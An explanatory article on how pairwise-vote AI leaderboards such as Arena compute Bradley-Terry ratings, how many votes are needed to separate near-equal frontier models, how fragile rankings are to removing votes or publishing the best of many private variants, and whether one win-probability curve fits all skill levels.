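# Whether Pairwise Preference Ratings of AI Models Stay Meaningful Near the Frontier

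## How votes become a rating, and what the top of the leaderboard looks like

A preference leaderboard ranks language models by asking people which of two answers they like better. The best-known example is Arena, a public website that started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Visitors type in any request, read answers from two unnamed models and pick the better one. Arena uses millions of these choices to compute a numerical rating for each model, then lists the models in order of rating.

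Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, pointed to two weaknesses of ordinary benchmarks: fixed test questions can leak into training data, and for many real requests nobody can write down the correct answer. Voting on answers to fresh questions avoids both problems. The team asked for comparisons instead of scores because a large crowd is unlikely to agree on a grading standard, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer.

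Pairwise comparison is easiest when the two answers clearly differ in quality. Answers from frontier models (the strongest available at a given time) often don't differ so clearly, which makes it harder to tell what a gap of five or fifty rating points means.

### From a vote to a rating

Arena calls each comparison a battle. The site draws two models and shows their answers side by side. The user can keep chatting until they are ready to vote, then chooses A, B, "tie" or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, and votes cast after that don't affect the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. A model needs at least 1,000 votes to be listed on the leaderboard, according to the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

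Arena discards some votes, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. One filter reduces the number of votes on the most repeated prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes. Others remove conversations in which the user tried to make a model reveal its name, and votes from people whose choices look arbitrary. Since May 2026, Arena has also counted votes from ordinary one-model chats that it turns into battles partway through. In these votes, users favored the answer on the left, and a model had an advantage if its maker had also made the model that wrote the earlier turns. Arena added a term to its calculation to account for each bias.

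What remains goes into the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every competitor a strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

so the log-odds of A winning (the logarithm of the chance that A wins divided by the chance that it loses) equal a − b. Other formulas would have been possible. As *Ranking Unraveled* (2024) lays out, rating systems of this family take the chance of a win to be some function of the difference in strength, and Bradley-Terry is what one gets by choosing the logistic function. That function is the win-probability curve. Nothing about language models dictates its shape.

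A model's strength can't be observed directly, so the program finds the set of strengths that makes the recorded votes most probable. This amounts to a logistic regression with one row per vote and one coefficient per model. Each row holds a 1 for one model, a −1 for its opponent, and the outcome, with a tie counted as half a win for each side. The penalty for a vote is minus the logarithm of the probability that the current strengths gave to the actual outcome, so a confident wrong prediction adds a large penalty. The program adjusts the strengths until the total penalty stops falling. It also gives less weight to each vote from a pair that has met often, so that the most frequent match-ups don't dominate the result.

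Leaderboards then convert the strengths to the Elo scale, familiar from chess. Arena's fitting code, reproduced in *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024), uses a scale of 400, a base of 10 and a starting value of 1000:

rating = 1000 + (400 / ln 10) × strength ≈ 1000 + 174 × strength

On this scale a lead of 400 points means 10:1 odds of winning. Smaller leads mean less than many readers would guess.

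| Rating gap | Chance that the higher-rated model wins |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 15 | 52% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

Rating gaps add up, a property called additivity. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, then A leads C by 200, and the rating model predicts that A will beat C 76% of the time, even if no one has ever voted on that pair. Additivity makes a large leaderboard possible. Arena's text table has 427 models, or about 91,000 pairs, and many of those pairs can never meet because Arena retired one model before the other existed. The fit connects them through chains of shared opponents. Additivity is also a strong assumption, since the 76% comes only from the formula.

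Only the differences between ratings are meaningful. Adding 100 points to every model's rating would leave every prediction unchanged, so the zero point has to be set by convention. Chiang and colleagues do this by setting one model's strength to zero. The code example in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the post with which Arena (then LMArena) released its ranking software, gives Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a rating of 1124. On the live leaderboard the same model is in 95th place, where ratings are in the 1440s, because the two tables have different zero points. For the same reason, Arena ratings aren't comparable with those from the company Scale AI. Scale's *Methodology* uses the same formula and conversion, but Scale has its own evaluators, prompts and list of models.

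### Why leaderboards gave up running updates

Arena did not begin with a joint fit. For the launch in May 2023, Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Chatbot Arena*, ranked the models with the Elo system proper, which the United States Chess Federation adopted in 1960. Elo uses the same curve but changes the ratings after every game:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − predicted result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how far one vote can move a rating. If K is 32 and two models have the same rating, the winner gains 16 points and the loser drops 16, so a single vote opens a 32-point gap. In November 2026, only 26 points separated first and tenth place on Arena.

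Updating ratings after each game makes sense in chess. Players improve and decline, so recent games should count more, and a federation can update two players without looking up anyone else's games. Neither reason applies to language models. LMSYS, which then ran the site, pointed out in its December 2023 update, *Chatbot Arena*, that it had every model's whole history and that a model with fixed weights doesn't get better or worse from week to week. The order of the votes is therefore noise, and updating Elo after each vote lets that noise into the ratings. The team had tried to tune K so that ratings would stay stable while new models could still climb quickly. It then shuffled the votes into 1,000 random orders and computed Elo on each, which steadied the ratings but made the error margins too wide. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil go further in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry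 and Elo Models*, objecting that the running score never converges, however many votes come in, whereas the joint fit does.

The switch hardly changed the ranking. It made the error margins narrower and more accurate, but it relied more heavily on the assumption that each entry in the table is a single, unchanging model. This was immediately a problem for LMSYS, which had been pooling the votes for two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. When it separated them, the March 2023 version was rated 1201 and the June version 1152. Voters may have preferred the older version, but LMSYS also considered the possibility that the mix of users and prompts had changed in the meantime, and it put the older version back on the site to collect new votes.

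### The top of the table in November 2026

Arena's latest text leaderboard, dated November 22, includes 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026). The last column below shows the result of applying the Bradley-Terry formula to the rating gap between each model and the leader.

| Place | Model | Rating | Predicted chance that the leader beats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 1527 | – |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 1520 | 51% |
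| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 1512 | 52% |
| 4 | Muse Wonder (Meta) | 1512 | 52% |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 1507 | 53% |
| 6 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 1504 | 53% |
| 7 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 1503 | 53% |
| 8 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 1502 | 54% |
| 9 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 1502 | 54% |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 1501 | 54% |

The top-ranked model should therefore lose 46 votes out of 100 to the model in tenth place. Ratings are also close much further down the list. In the full table that Arena published at about the same time, the 50th model is 55 points behind the leader and the 100th is 87 points behind, so the 100th model should still win 38 votes out of 100 against the leader.

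Error margins make the order even less certain. In the full table, the leader is rated 1526±10, based on only 4,273 votes, and the runner-up 1522±5. Arena also gives each model a rank spread, which is the best and worst place that the margins allow. For the best place, Arena counts as ahead only the models whose entire margin lies above the model's own. For the worst, it counts every other model whose margin reaches above the bottom of the model's own. The top two models both have a spread of 1 to 3. The model in tenth place could be anywhere from 4th to 21st, and a new entry from the Chinese company Moonshot, with just under 4,000 votes, could be anywhere from 9th to 50th.

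More votes will shrink these margins, though slowly when the gaps are this small. The margins cover only the noise from having a limited number of votes, so more votes won't fix other errors. Chiang and colleagues computed the margins with a method that remains valid even if the Bradley-Terry formula is wrong. In that case, the interval surrounds the best-fitting strength, which may still predict particular match-ups badly, so a margin of ±5 is not evidence that the formula fits.

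Claude Opus 4.6 joined the leaderboard in February 2026 and Claude Fable 5.1 in September, at twice the price per token, yet their ratings are one point apart. Perhaps the newer model is no better at what people ask for here; Arena itself describes the text table as a test of "everyday chat". Or perhaps it is better and the voters can't tell. Chiang and colleagues tested how reliable the voters are, but their results don't show which explanation is right. They had graduate students fact-check the answers from 160 battles for each of two pairs of models. The crowd agreed with the students 73% to 83% of the time, not far below the students' 79% to 90% agreement with each other. That is reassuring for those pairs, but they matched GPT-4 Turbo against two much weaker models, Llama-2-13B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The crowd preferred GPT-4 Turbo in 81% and 76% of the battles, which correspond to Elo gaps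 of 200 points or more. No two models in the current top 100 are nearly that far apart.

### Who relies on the ratings, and who pays

Every major laboratory uses the leaderboard, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (Constantin, 2026). Arena sells laboratories and other companies detailed analyses of how models do with its users. By June 2026, eight months after its launch, this service was bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year. Laboratories can also test unreleased models on the site under code names, including several variants at a time. Arena's *How It Works* tells voters that some of their feedback goes to developers to help them improve their models.

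Arena's customers are therefore largely the companies it ranks. This is a conflict of interest, though it isn't evidence that anyone has biased a rating. Arena publishes its ranking code and a portion of its votes, so outsiders can check the calculation on that portion but can't rerun the full leaderboard.

The money also makes small rating differences commercially important. "First place on Arena" is useful in a product announcement whether the lead is 70 points or 7.

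### Order, prediction and distance

People want different things from a rating, and some of these ask much more of the method than others.

A laboratory that wants to announce first place cares about the order of the models. The exact shape of the win-probability curve matters little for this, since stretching or squeezing the scale leaves the order unchanged. But a meaningful order requires enough votes to tell neighboring models apart, and voters' preferences must form a single order. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the fit will still produce a ranked list, even though no ranking matches all three preferences.

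A company thinking of replacing one model with another needs to predict how often users will prefer the new one. For that, the curve that converts rating differences into win rates has to be right, at least for the pair in question. Anyone with enough direct votes on the pair can test this by comparing the actual share of wins with the predicted share, but they could also just use the actual share. The rating is most useful for pairs with few direct votes, where it is also hardest to check. A leaderboard can rank two models correctly and still predict the wrong win rate, for instance if the higher-rated model is supposed to win 64% of the time and wins 56%.

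People also use ratings to judge how much better one model is than another. Arena's overview page recommends MiMo-V2.6-Pro, a model rated 1481, as "near-frontier performance at 1/10th the price", which assumes that a gap of 46 points is small. Forecasters also rely on the size of gaps when they draw a line through the ratings of successive models and take its slope as the speed of progress. These uses require scale invariance, which means that a given gap has the same meaning at every level of skill. To measure quality, and not just the odds of winning a vote, the points must also form an interval scale, on which equal differences in points represent equal differences in quality, just as equal differences in degrees Celsius represent equal differences in temperature.

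Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70B on sets of 30 prompts per topic, using another language model to pick the winners. GPT-4 won 97% of the time on Python game programming and 53% on movie recommendations, which correspond to Elo gaps of nearly 600 points and about 20. An overall rating gap blends such differences, so it depends on what users happened to ask that month. Leaving ties out of Arena's calculation also widens the gap between first place and 300th from 238 points to 337, though it barely changes the order at the top.

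## How many votes it takes to separate the best models

Even if voters like two models equally well, their votes will rarely split exactly in half. A lead is evidence that voters prefer one model only if it is larger than chance would likely produce, and the number of votes needed to detect a real preference rises steeply as the lead shrinks.

Suppose A's true rating is g points above B's. For small gaps the win-probability curve is almost a straight line, and A's chance of winning is about

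0.5 + 0.00144 × g

After n direct votes between the two, A's observed share of wins has a 95% margin of error of about 0.98/√n. The interval excludes a tie once this margin is smaller than A's advantage. Setting the two equal gives

n ≈ (0.98 / 0.00144g)² ≈ 464,000 / g²

so halving the gap quadruples the votes.

| Rating gap | Win rate | Direct votes for the margin to equal the lead | Direct votes for an 80% chance of detecting the lead |
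|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64.0% | 45 | 92 |
| 50 | 57.1% | 184 | 376 |
| 10 | 51.4% | 4,600 | 9,500 |
| 5 | 50.7% | 18,500 | 37,900 |
| 2 | 50.3% | 116,000 | 237,000 |
| 1 | 50.1% | 464,000 | 947,000 |

The last column is needed because the observed share of wins is as likely to fall below the true share as above it. With 18,500 votes, a real 5-point lead would therefore be statistically significant only about half the time. Detecting it with 80% probability requires roughly twice as many votes.

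Arena has far fewer direct votes per pair than this. If its 9.2 million text votes were spread evenly over 91,000 pairs, each pair would have about 100, enough to detect a gap of about 70 points.

### How indirect comparisons help

The joint fit gets around this by using chains of shared opponents. In a single chain, such as A against C and C against B, the errors of the two comparisons add up, and each vote gives only a quarter as much information about A against B as a direct vote. But a large leaderboard has hundreds of such chains, and a vote on A against C also helps to place A relative to every other model.

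As a rule of thumb, a model with N votes against opponents of similar strength has a 95% margin of about 681/√N rating points. For the 4,273 votes of November's top model, this gives ±10, which matches the margin Arena reports. Separating two models 5 points apart then takes about 37,000 votes for each of them. Direct votes could separate a single pair with fewer votes, but would need far more for a whole group. Fifty evenly matched models form 1,225 pairs, and detecting a 5-point gap in every pair would take about 23 million votes if only direct votes counted, compared with 0.9 million using the joint fit. This saving depends entirely on the formula's assumption that strengths are additive. If they aren't, the indirect votes don't measure how the two models compare head to head.

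Lopsided battles also help less because their outcomes are mostly predictable. Under Bradley-Terry, a vote between models 400 points apart carries a third as much information as one between equals. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), models usually have equal chances of appearing in a battle, but the site can show new and leading models more often, which directs some votes to where they are most useful.

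New models still start with few votes. Arena averages about 43,000 votes per model, which would be enough to separate models 5 points apart, but the top model in November had a tenth of that. Frontier models are mostly new, so ratings are least precise at the frontier, where the gaps are smallest.

### What the intervals cover

The bootstrap is a common way to get error margins. A program draws votes at random from the existing set until it has a new set of the same size, in which some votes appear more than once and others not at all. It then refits the ratings, and repeats the whole process many times. A model's interval is the range containing the middle 95% of its ratings. The interval estimates how much the rating would move if Arena collected the same number of votes again, from the same sort of people asking the same sort of questions.

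It also assumes that the votes are independent, but they aren't quite, because one person can vote many times. If a person's votes tend to resemble each other, 1,000 votes from 200 people contain less information than 1,000 votes from 1,000 people, and an ordinary bootstrap will make the margins too narrow.

Readers often call two models tied if their intervals overlap, which is a stricter test for separating them than testing the difference between their ratings. If two models have margins of ±5 and ratings 8 points apart, their intervals overlap by 2 points. But independent errors partly cancel, so the margin on the difference is √(5² + 5²) ≈ 7, not 10, and a difference of 8±7 excludes zero. Waiting until the intervals no longer overlap takes twice as many votes as testing the difference. In November, the top model's lead of 4±11 over the second wasn't close to passing either test.

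A rank interval differs from a rating interval because a model's rank depends on all its rivals at once. Arena derives its rank spread from overlapping rating intervals, without correcting for the number of comparisons. In *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) instead tested each model against every other one, using a stricter significance threshold to account for the number of tests, and counted how many rivals were significantly better or worse. On a public set of 140,000 Arena votes covering 45 models, their intervals matched Arena's rank spread for about half the models and were wider for the rest. OpenAI's o3, in 2nd place, had a range of 2nd to 7th by both methods. Claude Sonnet 4, in 32nd place, had a range of 27th to 32nd by Arena's method and 25th to 35th by theirs.

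Arena's overlap rule is too strict for any one pair, but it doesn't correct for testing against 44 rivals. These two flaws partly offset each other, so the results are close.

Bootstrapping the ranks themselves works badly when models are truly tied. In Neuhof and Benjamini's simulations, which used benchmark-style scores rather than votes, bootstrap intervals meant to include the true rank 95% of the time did so 98% of the time without ties and 66% with them. If five models tie for best, each one's interval should run from 1st to 5th. But the original sample puts them in an order by chance, and resampling tends to preserve that order.

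### Removing a handful of votes

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change first place. There are too many possible sets to test them all, so they estimated how much each vote affected the rating gap between two models and removed the votes that did most to keep the leader ahead. They then refitted the ratings, which confirmed every reversal they found. The search can miss a smaller set, so their counts are upper limits on the number of votes that must be removed.

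They did this both for plain ranks and for ranks based on bootstrap intervals. The second kind of rank equals the best place in Arena's rank spread, so several models can share first place. They counted any model joining or leaving the group tied for first as a change.

| Dataset | Judge | Votes | Removals that change first place: plain ranks | Removals that change first place: interval-based ranks |
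|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Human | 57,477 | 2 | 29 |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 49,938 | 9 | 75 |
| Vision Arena | Human | 29,845 | 28 | 125 |
| Search Arena | Human | 24,469 | 61 | 25 |
| WebDev Arena | Human | 10,501 | 18 | 160 |
| MT-bench | Human | 3,355 | 92 | 92 |
| MT-bench | Language model | 2,400 | 40 | 40 |

Intervals usually help, but in Search Arena, changing the group sharing first place required removing fewer votes than replacing the leader did.

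The two decisive votes in Chatbot Arena were upsets in which a version of GPT-4 lost to a much weaker model, once on a question about packaging Python code and once on a request for C++ project ideas. Upsets matter so much because a vote affects a rating in proportion to how far the result is from the prediction. If a model has a 91% chance of winning, a loss affects its rating about ten times as much as a win.

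Removing just two of the 57,477 votes changed the top-ranked model, largely because the top two models, both versions of GPT-4, had very similar ratings. When Huang and colleagues took out every battle involving the second-placed model, changing the leader required 38 removals, and when they took out second to fifth place, it required 63. The percentage is also a bit misleading, since most of the 57,477 votes didn't involve either of the top two models, while every vote the team removed to swap two models involved at least one of them. Removing votes at random had far less effect. Deleting a random 1% of the votes, nearly 600, left the same model on top in 77 runs out of 100. In every other dataset, the leader stayed the same in all 100 runs.

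So the experiment is a poor guide to ordinary sampling noise, but it is more useful for showing what can happen when someone removes votes by a rule, as Arena does when it filters out repeated prompts and suspicious voters. If a filter happens to remove more of one model's losses to weaker models than another's, a few dozen votes could decide which model ranks first.

MT-bench was the most robust of the language-model datasets. It consists of 80 carefully written questions, and most of its human judges were graduate students. Huang and colleagues suggest that the questions and the expert judges explain the result. The judges can't be the whole explanation, because MT-bench was also comparatively robust when a language model did the judging. A simpler factor is that MT-bench compared only six models, so each had a large share of the votes, and the leader, GPT-4, may have had a larger lead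 over second-place Claude-v1. These results give no reason to expect MT-bench to be as robust with ten near-equal models. Rankings outside AI can be fragile too. In a set of 109,892 NBA games, removing 17 changed the top team.

*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) extended the test to adding and reversing votes. On the same Chatbot Arena votes, 5 removals, 9 additions or 3 reversals changed the leader. On MT-bench, it took 92 removals, as before, or 46 reversals. Reversing a vote takes away a win and adds a loss, so it should have about the same effect as two removals.

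The two teams' counts don't always agree. For WebDev Arena, Oyarhoseini and colleagues had to remove 179 votes, while the earlier search needed to remove 18. Both searches are approximate, and details such as the treatment of ties may matter, so the exact counts deserve less weight than the broad pattern. Both teams found that crowdsourced leaderboards with close rivals are fragile and that MT-bench is less so.

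Their stricter test counted a reversal only if the lower of two neighboring models ended up above the other with no overlap between the two intervals. This took 13 times as many changes to the votes, on average, as reversing the plain order, but removing 19 votes was enough at 22nd place in Chatbot Arena. The team also removed whole models, as happens when a leaderboard drops a retired model's votes. Removing the most influential model from Chatbot Arena, which had 6% of the votes, moved 28 others and changed five of the top ten places.

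### Publishing the best of several attempts

The noise discussed so far is as likely to raise a model's rating as to lower it. But if a developer can test several versions and publish only the best, the noise is more likely to raise the published rating.

Suppose a company tests ten variants that all have a true rating of 1500. Each gets 3,000 votes, so its measured rating has a standard error of about 6.3 points. The highest of ten such ratings is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true rating, so the company can expect its highest-rated variant to score about 1510. The expected overestimate rises to 13 points with 27 variants, or to 17 points with ten variants that get only 1,000 votes each. In November's table, 10 extra points would have moved the tenth-placed model up to fifth.

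The bonus shrinks as the chosen variant collects more votes. The pooled rating is on average 5 points too high after 3,000 new votes and 1 point too high after 27,000. Discarding the original votes would remove the bias at once.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4 and that Google tested ten. The research team was led from the AI company Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. In a simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points. The team also submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097.

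LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed the size of the effect. The simulation's result depends on how much the variants differ, and the researchers chose that spread themselves. LMArena put the real bias at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it would fall to zero as new votes came in. The calculation above gives 14 points for 50 equal variants, so LMArena's estimate looks about right for luck alone. Any larger gain has to come from real differences between the variants, and LMArena argued that helping developers find their best model is good.

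LMArena also said that the identical copies' intervals overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. This is true, but it hardly answers the complaint, since a developer can exploit that noise by choosing the higher score. The intervals for the larger model's two versions also overlap slightly, but their scores differ by 38 points, more than the margin of error of roughly 31 on that difference, so voters probably did prefer one version.

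The other part of the dispute was about access. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, and found that some of their models appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, against about 3% for the small company Reka. More battles give a developer narrower margins of error and more examples of what Arena's users ask. In a training experiment, raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% lifted a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of Arena-style prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that a language model judges ArenaHard and that its results are weak evidence about human votes. It also said that it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience, and that any developer may test privately.

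The researchers wanted Arena to publish every score and to cap private variants, at perhaps three per developer. Arena has done neither. Its April 2026 policy still lets developers test multiple variants, "subject to our system's constraints", and withdraw them. But Arena has gone further on labeling. In 2025 it planned to mark a model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. Now any model tested anonymously before release gets a "preliminary" score until it has enough fresh votes, though Arena doesn't specify how many. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models.

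A milder form of this bias occurs even without private testing. If ten models are equally good and each rating has a margin of ±5, the top-ranked model's rating will be about 4 points too high on average. Noise also makes the gaps between models look larger than they are. This is one reason Szczecinski (2026), in *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians*, recommends using one scale to compute the ratings and a different one to predict results.

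### Errors that more votes leave in place

Enough fresh votes will shrink sampling noise and the bonus from picking a lucky variant, but not a bias that the votes share. Suppose a feature of a model's style, unrelated to quality, raises its Arena rating by 5 points. With 4,000 votes, the margin is ±11, which easily covers the error. With 464,000 votes, the margin is ±1, and the interval excludes the correct rating. The bootstrap can't reveal the problem because every resample contains the same bias.

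In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from converted chats. It expected them to narrow the confidence intervals and stabilize the ranks sooner, but more of these votes would not have removed the two biases that Arena had to correct. The new battles also had longer and harder prompts, with more coding, so the ratings now reflect a somewhat different mix of work.

More votes don't remove differences in how well a model does different kinds of work. Neuhof and Benjamini distinguish a confidence interval for a model's average performance from a prediction interval for its rank on a new task. The confidence interval narrows as data come in, but the prediction interval may stay wide however much data there is, because models are better at some tasks than others. Someone choosing a model to review contracts needs the prediction interval, but the margin beside an Arena rating is a confidence interval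 for average performance.

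## The assumption that one win-probability curve fits every level

The Bradley-Terry formula uses the same win-probability curve for every pair of models, so a 100-point lead implies a 64% win rate whether the two models are weak ones from 2023 or the current leaders. More votes make the ratings more precise, but they can't correct the formula if this assumption is wrong.

In its general form, the assumption is

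P(A beats B) = F(a − b)

where a and b are the strengths of A and B, and F is a symmetric curve that rises with the gap and passes through 50% at zero. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons*, treat this as a family of models, one for each choice of F. Only the difference a − b enters the formula, so every member of the family has scale invariance, which Bodwin and Zhang (2022), in *Opponent Indifference in Rating Systems*, call translation invariance. Bradley-Terry also assumes that F is the logistic curve. Either assumption can fail without the other, and detecting the two failures takes different evidence.

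### Adding up the steps

Additivity follows from the logistic curve, because log-odds are then differences in strength. For three models,

(a − b) + (b − c) = a − c

so the log-odds of A over B plus those of B over C equal those of A over C. Adding log-odds is the same as multiplying odds, which makes examples easy to work out. If A beats B 64% of the time, the odds are 64 to 36, or 1.78:1. If B also beats C 64% of the time, A's odds against C must be 1.78 × 1.78 = 3.16:1, which is a 76% win rate.

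Suppose A beats C only 70% of the time. That corresponds to a gap of 147 points, but the two steps add up to 200. No set of three ratings can match all three win rates, so the fit gets each one slightly wrong.

The converse also holds. I. J. Good showed in 1955 that if odds multiply like this for every triple, the win probabilities must have the Bradley-Terry form. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) recounts this result and gives an intuitive argument due to Jech. Suppose A and C never meet, but each plays B once. Count a win for A over C if A beats B and B beats C, count a win for C if both results go the other way, and ignore mixed results. In the example, A gets a win 41% of the time and C 13%, which is 3.16:1 again. Jech thought this was the only correct way to compare teams that haven't all played each other. Hamilton and colleagues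 find that claim "a little bold", and the method does ignore the possibility that A is unusually good against B in particular.

Easy prompts alone could produce a result like 70%. Suppose voters choose at random on half the prompts because they are so easy, and follow Bradley-Terry exactly on the other half. If model A beats B 64% of the time overall, and B beats C at the same rate, then each wins 78% of the time on the harder half. Bradley-Terry then predicts that A beats C 93% of the time on that half. Averaging this with 50% on the easy half gives 71% overall.

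In this example additivity fails but scale invariance holds. The overall win rate still depends only on the gap between the models, although the curve is flatter and levels off at 75%. Refuting scale invariance requires comparing models at different levels. Suppose A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time. If A then beats C 76% of the time among weak models but 70% among strong ones, no single curve fits both levels.

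Shah and colleagues describe another test that works for any F. If people prefer A to B more strongly than C to D, they must also prefer A to C more strongly than B to D, because ratings that satisfy a − b > c − d also satisfy a − c > b − d. Their counterexample uses four cars, A to D, that travel 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometers per liter and rank in the same order for comfort. Buyers always choose the more efficient car if the difference is at least 10 kilometers per liter, and otherwise go mostly by comfort. They might then prefer A to B 75% of the time and C to D 63% of the time, yet prefer A to C 88% of the time and B to D every time. One rating per car can't reproduce these choices, even though everyone agrees on the order of the cars.

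### How much of this a ranking needs

If a leaderboard only needs to rank models in the right order, weaker assumptions, known as stochastic transitivity, are enough. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) gives three versions. Each sets a minimum for how often A must beat C when A usually beats B and B usually beats C. The table applies them to win rates of 60% and 70%.

| Assumption | Requirement for A against C | In this example |
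|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | At least 50% | 50% or more |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | At least the smaller step | 60% or more |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | At least the larger step | 70% or more |
| Additivity (Bradley-Terry) | The odds multiply | Exactly 78% |

*Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) explains that every one-curve model satisfies strong transitivity, which implies moderate transitivity, which in turn implies weak transitivity. Preferences that run in a circle violate even weak transitivity. Assuming one curve is much more restrictive than assuming strong transitivity. Shah and colleagues prove that with four or more items, some sets of preferences satisfy strong transitivity but remain far from every one-curve model. They also cite older experiments on human choice, including one by Ballinger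 and colleagues, who rejected every curve they tried but found that strong transitivity usually held.

If strong transitivity holds, Bradley-Terry often ranks models in the right order, though the rating gaps may be wrong. When every model meets every other equally often, Bradley-Terry ranks them by total wins. Strong transitivity means that the better of two models does at least as well against every opponent, so it can't have fewer expected wins.

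An Elo fit can rank models in the wrong order even when their head-to-head results are transitive. *On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) studies cases where A narrowly beats B and C, but B beats C by a wide margin. Suppose A wins 55% of its games against each, and B wins 95% against C. After 100 games per pair, A has 110 wins and B has 140, so the fit ranks B first even though A beats both B and C.

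Without additivity, we can no longer infer much from the leaderboard about pairs of models that were never compared. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, we can conclude only that A beats C at least 64% of the time. Shah and colleagues show that when comparisons are spread across all pairs, we can in principle estimate every win rate about as accurately under strong transitivity as under Bradley-Terry. But the estimator that does this has to search all possible orderings, which is impractical, and Arena doesn't have votes on every pair.

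### What would make the curve true

The logistic curve might be more than a convenience if the way people choose between answers happens to produce it. Several stories lead there.

The oldest comes from the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who in 1927 modeled each performance as a fixed strength plus random noise. The judge picks the better performance. If the noise is normally distributed, independent and equally large for everyone, F is the normal curve. If the noise instead follows the slightly lopsided Gumbel distribution, F is logistic. Hamilton and colleagues explain how each kind of noise could arise. An overall impression that averages many small stimuli is approximately normal, whereas one set by the strongest stimulus typically follows a Gumbel distribution.

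For chatbots, the noise would include the luck of a particular answer, how well the prompt suits the model, and the voter's taste. Such noise plausibly exists, but it is less plausible that it is the same size everywhere. If the noise doubles, a lead that produced a 64% win rate produces 57%. Stronger models might be more consistent, which would make the curve steeper. Two models from the same laboratory may do well and badly on the same prompts, so that their noise partly cancels and a small difference in strength is easier to detect.

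A second story is a contest won by the best of many random draws. Suppose A draws m random numbers, B draws n from the same distribution, and the highest number wins. Each of the m + n numbers is equally likely to be the highest, so

P(A beats B) = m / (m + n)

This is exactly Bradley-Terry, with the logarithm of the number of draws as the strength. A model with twice as many draws as its opponent has 2:1 odds of winning, which is a 67% win rate and a lead of about 120 rating points. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* uses this derivation, and a comment on it gives a simpler version in which each player puts tickets into a hat and the owner of the drawn ticket wins. If ratings work this way, a steady rise in rating points means exponential growth in whatever the tickets stand for.

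Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, found something similar in Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. He trained about 200 agents with AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns by playing against itself, and then had saved versions play each other 1,024 times per pair. An agent with twice as much training compute as its opponent won roughly two-thirds of the games. The random-draw story fits these results only approximately. It predicts a gain of 400 rating points for ten times the compute, but Jones's fitted slope was 500, which implies a 70% win rate for a doubling. Jones said that on this evidence the resemblance could only count as serendipity. The ratings also stopped rising once the agents played perfectly.

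Some evidence also comes from language models, though it concerns tasks, not votes. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats a task as an opponent whose number of draws is proportional to the time the task takes a person, so doubling that time should halve a model's odds of success. In data from the evaluation group METR on 14 models, from GPT-2 to OpenAI's o1, doubling the time divided the odds by between 1.6 and 2.2. Most of these figures were below 2, which the post attributes to noise in the measured task lengths.

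Some AI systems draft n answers and submit the one that a scoring program rates highest, a method that *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) describes as widely used in practice. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that if the judge ranks answers the same way as the scoring program, such a system beats a single draft from the same model at most n/(n + 1) of the time. The win rate falls below this limit when the drafts coincide, as they do for questions like "What is the capital of France?" If a single draft is the best possible answer half the time, extra drafts can never raise the win rate above 75%. With 1,000 drafts, the n/(n + 1) formula implies a lead of 1,200 rating points, but a 75% win rate corresponds to only 191. If a single draft is the best possible answer 90% of the time, the ceiling is 55%, or 35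 points.

So the random-draw story suits hard, open-ended requests, where there is always a better answer. Under the same story, the win-probability curve for everyday questions should flatten as models improve, because answers to those questions can only get so good.

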